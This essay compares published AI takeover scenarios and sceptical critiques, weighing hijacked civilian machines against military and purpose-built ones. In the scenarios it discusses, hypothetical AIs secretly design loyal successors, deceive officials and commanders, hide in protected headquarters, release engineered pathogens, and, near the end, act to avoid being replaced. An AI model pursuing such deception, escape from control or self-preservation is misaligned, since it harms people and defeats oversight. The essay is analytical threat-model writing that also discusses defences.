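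The same butlers are much less dangerous if people still run the police, the army, the power grid and the news. An attacker who broke into every butler might then kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people, but would not win.

One reader of the essay objected that if people kept control of robot factories, military drones and laboratories, the story could never reach the step where the AI kills everyone. The reader accepted that an AI might talk its way past human control, or that people might not recognise the dangerous machines in advance, but argued that neither follows merely from an AI being cleverer than people. Another reader distinguished forecasts from exploratory engineering, working out what would be possible under assumptions that almost nobody expects to hold. Roko's story works well as exploratory engineering, but it is poor evidence that hijacked machines could defeat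 a society that still controls its own defences.

One reader suggested a version that needs no killer robots. AI systems gradually take over farming, energy, industry and freight because they do the work better, and then they sabotage it. Most people starve, freeze or go without medicine, and war and anarchy keep the survivors from organising. The usual limits on reach and lethality don't apply, because stopping deliveries can starve people who are nowhere near the lorries. This could in principle cause a global catastrophe, but only if AI already ran most of the supply chain and too few ordinary lorries, farm machines and trained people were left to replace it.

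### A protected base

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen if AIs everywhere joined forces against humanity. By defeat he meant that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thought they could do this without being much cleverer than people, because there would be so many of them. He assumed that training the first AI with human-like abilities would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second:

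**10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years**

The computers that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers. Karnofsky simplified heavily to get this figure, but the argument would still hold if the figure were far off.

People could still defeat these AIs by shutting down the buildings where most of them run. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run computers and factories without anyone shutting them down. Human allies might buy it for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's computers while appearing to work for it. From there they could build robots, drones and other military equipment, develop weapons such as pathogens, or break into enough computer systems to disable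 everyone else's equipment.

Cars come up only in passing. Karnofsky expects AIs to end up working throughout the economy, perhaps operating large numbers of cars, robots and military drones, but says this "isn't strictly necessary" for them to be dangerous. Armed drones could help the AIs defend a headquarters. Civilian cars would be much less useful, because they could block the roads to it for only hours or days, and the AIs might need years to build their forces.

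He gives civilian robots two other roles. People might unknowingly manufacture robots with hidden access for the AIs, which would save the AIs from building a force in secret. And people might get little use out of their own robots if they shut down every AI they caught helping the headquarters. Idle robots would help the attacker, because a country that depends on robots can't switch off their AI without stopping its own factories and deliveries. This is a more plausible use for a civilian fleet than sending it into battle, though it too requires a much more automated economy than today's.

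Karnofsky also considers a world that has deliberately created very few AIs. One AI breaks into enough servers to copy itself, recruits a few people and makes money until its allies are running huge numbers of copies. An observer might mistake this for an investment firm renting computers. The AI doesn't seize cars or robots, and a hijacking would only attract attention. Karnofsky calls all these details speculative.

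### Robots that people pay for

One of the most widely discussed scenarios of 2025, written by a small group of forecasters, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In the version that ends in disaster, one of the company's AIs secretly designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to people. The successor comes to advise most senior officials. It could perhaps stage a coup as early as the end of 2027, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it stays useful and gains power through ordinary lobbying.

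In one takeover story, the United States and China fear each other's weapons, and in 2028 both set up special economic zones where AIs plan the factories and governments waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and the AIs direct human workers through phones and smart glasses. The forecasters compare this to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making aircraft and tanks. The car industry's factories are therefore more useful to these AIs than its cars, and people let the AIs use them.

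By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. The two countries' AIs later agree on a joint successor, and people mistake the agreement for a peace treaty. In mid-2030 the successor releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. No hijacked cars or household robots take part in the fighting.

A rough calculation shows why the AI would want a disease as well as robots. The forecasters think the robot economy would double in size in about a year, or faster with help from the human economy. If robot output doubled once a year from the end of 2028, the number built by mid-2030, a year and a half later, would be

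**(12 million ÷ ln 2) × (2^1.5 − 1) ≈ 32 million**

Here 12 million is the yearly output at the start, and ln 2, about 0.69, comes from adding up output that grows continuously. If output doubled every six months, the figure would be about 61 million. Either way, people would outnumber these robots by more than 130 to one. This count excludes the drones and any robots built earlier, but it suggests that even an AI with an enormous robot industry would struggle to kill everyone with robots alone.

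*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also relies on disease. In its central story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer's control, gets money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease that causes cancer. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and, here too, build robots because they need the labour, which gives Sable the industry it lacked. Hijacked cars have no important role. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration and expect a real superintelligence to do something people would not have thought of.

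### An afterthought in 2014

MIRI asked the public for such stories in 2014, in a LessWrong post titled *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. The post begins with an older scenario by Yudkowsky, in which an AI designs proteins and tricks somebody into helping it make microscopic machines. MIRI wanted other ways for an AI on an internet-connected computer to gain control of substantial physical resources or manufacturing, preferably with technology that ordinary scientists expected within 15 years. It also welcomed partial suggestions, and gave the example that an AI could take control of a self-driving car over the internet and "probably that could be useful in some schemes".

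Readers who replied mostly preferred other schemes, in which an AI runs a hugely successful company, gives advice so good that everyone follows it, blackmails humanity with pathogens, or founds a country and runs it well. In the scheme closest to a machine hijacking, an AI breaks into one computer after another until it can send out a software company's updates, but it uses the computers to think, hide its existence and operate factory robots.

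One reader argued that breaking into machines might achieve little, because damaging equipment is much easier than making it do something useful. Stuxnet reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, but whoever controlled it could not have used Iran's nuclear programme to build weapons and fire them at Iran. Another reader disagreed, citing the idea in the novel *Dune* that whoever can destroy a thing controls it. That may be true of a power grid that a country can't replace, but it is less true of cars, which people can stop using.

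More recent writing on AI risk also tends to mention existing machines only briefly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" as having no body but being able to control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory to design robots for itself. The definition includes both hijackable and purpose-built machines but does not compare how useful each would be to an attacker.

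*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, criticizes writing on AI risk for rarely explaining which specific scenarios would lead to catastrophe. Writers often point instead to self-replicating nanotechnology, AI that rapidly improves itself, or superhuman manipulation, and an AI with any of these abilities would have little need to hijack cars or other machines.

### The exercise that starts with a hijacking

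Robot Insurgency, an exercise by Smith and colleagues, reverses the usual order by starting with the hijacking. The players learn only a week later that AI agents are behind it and are taking over factories. The agents' motive is unknown, and the premise doesn't explain what they controlled before the attack. The hijacked cars and drones create the emergency but don't help the agents reach the factories. The agents' growing power comes from the computer systems they have entered.

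RAND held the exercise in 2025 and set it in late 2025 or early 2026, with technology and politics much as they were at the time. The players couldn't tell who was responsible, so they looked for steps that would make sense in any case. They wanted to better defend infrastructure and military communications, isolate suspect data centres, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

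They disagreed about the public's role in the two runs where they discussed it. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Resistance from owners is one of the main reasons a hijacked fleet would not last, so official advice to leave the machines alone could prolong an attack. But advice to smash them could leave a country without its lorries.

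After learning that AI agents were responsible, players in all four runs wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and in one run they asked for communications that the agents could not have compromised. Although this story gives seized machines a larger role than the others do, the players soon worried more about other things, mostly networks and infrastructure.

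### Seized, military and purpose-built machines

| Story | How the AI overpowers people | Kind of machine | What the AI controls beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stuxnet, not Skynet* | A virus, military drones, household robots, home printers or a manipulated war | All three kinds, many of them supplied by the AI | The leading AI laboratories, an automated economy, and what experts see |
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Its own forces, pathogens, or disabling other people's equipment | Mostly purpose-built; seized or military machines may help | Protected computers and property, often with human allies |
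| The OpenBrain scenario | Biological weapons, then drones | Purpose-built | Both leading countries' AI systems, political institutions and a robot industry |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | An engineered disease, then advanced technology | Robots that people build to replace lost workers | Computers, money and human helpers |
| Yudkowsky's protein story, in MIRI's request | Microscopic machines; the request doesn't describe the final attack | Purpose-built | An internet connection and one human helper |
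| Robot Insurgency, by Smith and colleagues | The exercise stops before anyone wins | Seized | The premise doesn't say |

In takeover stories, the AI mostly uses machines that it designed or that people built for it. Each kind has an advantage the others lack.

| | Seized civilian machines | Military machines | Purpose-built machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available at the start | Yes, in huge numbers | Yes, but far fewer | No |
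| Armed | No | Often | If the AI wants them to be |
| What the AI needs first | Access to makers' servers or software | Access to guarded systems, or the trust of the armed forces | Factories, materials and time |
| When people notice | Within minutes of the attack | Probably as quickly | During construction, unless they approve of it |
| Main weakness | They kill few people each and soon stop | There are too few for a global catastrophe | They take years to build |

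Takeover stories rarely combine seized machines with purpose-built ones, because which kind suits an AI depends on whether it can wait. An AI that can wait until it has millions of its own robots gains little by revealing itself early with stolen cars. One that must act sooner has to use machines that already exist, but it usually also lacks the factories, allies and control of information it would need to win after the first surprise.

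Military machines already exist, and many carry weapons. In the OpenBrain scenario, the AI gets access to them by winning commanders' trust rather than by hacking. It convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and they bring it into the armed forces even though they are uncomfortable removing people from decisions. Officers who had agreed to this might not notice anything wrong until the AI gave its own orders. Even then, there are few armed drones, so the AI would also need other weapons or control over the rest of the armed forces.

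Vermeer and colleagues draw the line between kinds of machine differently from most of the stories. They study hijacked robots as an "insider threat", like a trusted employee who turns on the company, and deliberately leave out robots that a hostile country builds for war. This division makes sense for defenders, since the owner of a hijacked robot has already let it into the building. But a robot that leaves the factory with hidden access for an AI is hard to classify, because the AI had it built as a weapon and its owner bought it as a household helper.

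### The sceptics

Timothy B. Lee argued in 2023 that intelligence is useful to anyone who wants to take over the world, but so are workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start without any of these. He especially doubted that AIs could build an army. Even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would need a permit for a large factory, he wrote, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The people it hired would work out what they were making, and some would report it.

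A remote island would also need a port and an airport before the factories could be built, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could produce small arms, but Lee thought a world war would require larger equipment. Lee and Turchin both object that people would see a robot industry and attack it before it was finished. The OpenBrain scenario avoids this objection by having governments compete to host the factories, which works only if people trust the AI for years.

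Roko's historical comparison has a similar weakness. He points out that the Spanish conquistadors needed nothing magical to defeat the Aztecs, only disease, gunpowder, steel and ordinary fighting. A sceptic replied to a similar comparison that Europeans were no cleverer than the people they conquered, and won because they brought diseases and modern weapons. Without those weapons, they would have needed decades to make new ones. An AI with only a server would likewise start without weapons.

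Another critic pointed out that new weapons take years to develop and build. The American F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Such projects need precise factories, specific materials, repeated tests and skills that people learn on the job. The critic also doubted that more thinking would speed up research much, since the number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years without an obvious acceleration in progress. One reply was that AIs would think and communicate much faster than people, so ideas would build up faster too. That is a better answer on research than on factories, because physical steps such as setting concrete would still take as long as they do now.

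Lee's objection and this critic's barely apply to seized machines, because nobody needs a permit or a 15-year programme to build cars that are already on the road. This is the best argument for taking the hijacking route seriously, and writers who defend takeover scenarios seldom make it. But existing machines like these can't do enough harm.

One of Lee's readers did argue that a rogue AI could exploit existing systems. Inside an Amazon warehouse, it could send goods anywhere without the workers noticing, and deceived customers might unpack and switch on swarms of toy robots or drones. Inside a navigation service, it could direct drivers into traffic jams and disrupt deliveries or keep people from voting. A sceptic found the examples interesting but had trouble seeing how an AI would get from traffic jams and consumer drones to ruling the world. The reader answered that an AI might want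 only to influence human affairs, for example by making it harder for certain people to vote or attend meetings. The sceptic agreed that this was possible but said it was very different from human extinction.

An AI could become powerful by quietly interfering with elections and deliveries, and it would have good reason to avoid running people over. A few well-chosen actions may matter more than a large fleet, as with drone raids on selected targets.

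Lee accepted that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and concluded that they should keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure. Vermeer and colleagues give examples of similar rules for robots. They suggest that makers could keep general-purpose AI out of the software that controls a robot's movements, limit the robot's speed and strength, and send updates only while it is plugged into an authorised charging station. They would also prefer specialised robots to general ones, since a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hijacked humanoid.

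Rules like these would help most against an outsider trying to seize a fleet suddenly. They would help less against an AI working for the manufacturer, which could put its code into an authorised update and wait until every robot had charged. Vermeer and colleagues also warn that rogue builders could ignore a ban and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. In the discussion of Lee's argument, one reader proposed that repair robots should obey only an on-site operator, who might control up to ten of them. Another objected that inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, but they can see whether it has human-like dexterity.

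Lee's more recent debate with Ajeya Cotra bears on how soon Roko's automated world could arrive. Lee estimates that going from a working prototype of a truly capable humanoid to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable ones would take 10 to 20 years. He recalls writing six years earlier that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They already worked well then, and the company that makes them has grown a great deal, but they still aren't everywhere. Cotra replies that AI might bypass humanoids altogether by inventing small self-replicating machines based partly on biology. If she is right, the AI would have even less use for a seized fleet.

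### Does the story have to be right in detail?

Defenders of takeover stories often say that critics demand too much. Roko accuses people who ask for a specific scenario of putting the human state "on a pedestal", as others once did with the human brain. He thinks that if an AI is vastly more capable than governments and armies, exactly how it beats them is a boring question. The OpenBrain scenario likewise compares predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. An amateur can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how.

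The reply has some force because an AI needs only one route to work. If there are m independent routes to takeover and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)^m**

If there were ten independent routes to takeover, each with a 4 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 34 per cent. Proving one of them impossible lowers that only to about 31 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and real routes aren't independent, since nearly all of them require an AI that wants power and can hide its plans. But the example shows why ruling out a takeover by robot butlers does little to reduce the total risk.

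The same calculation doesn't support any particular route to takeover. Someone who believes there is a 34 per cent chance of takeover may still think that hijacked cars contribute almost nothing to it. The chess comparison even counts against the hijacked-car route. Without knowing how a grandmaster will win, we can safely predict that they won't give away a queen for nothing. An AI that attacked with stolen cars and had nothing ready to follow would give away its secrecy in much the same way.

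Takeover stories can also mislead by leaving out details. A sceptic replied to MIRI's request with a story set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, wins all the accounting work of big companies and takes over the world. Calculation did become cheap, but no AI took over by selling it. The sceptic was arguing that a writer can make an AI look unbeatable by giving it any future technology, even though the technology would be just as powerful without the AI and everyone else would have it too. The same criticism applies to Roko's home printers, because if they could make dangerous drones, people who controlled their own printers could make defensive ones.

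The comparison with chess is most useful when nobody knows what the stronger player might do. A machine hijacking is an unusually specific plan, and anyone can check the numbers of vehicles, batteries and victims involved. Appealing to the AI's unknown cleverness therefore supports the plan only if that cleverness would change one of those numbers. It might, since a capable AI could reach several manufacturers at once, choose better targets or keep its machines hidden for longer, but it couldn't remove the machines' physical limits, such as a car's inability to climb stairs.

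Not every dangerous AI would be able to wait for the right moment. Karnofsky expects AIs to wait for a good chance of victory, and the OpenBrain AI waits until 2030, but an AI that expected its developers to replace it next week might act even if it would probably lose. Such an AI would be the most likely to seize whatever cars and drones it could reach. It would probably also be the least prepared for what came after, but it could still kill thousands of people before it lost.
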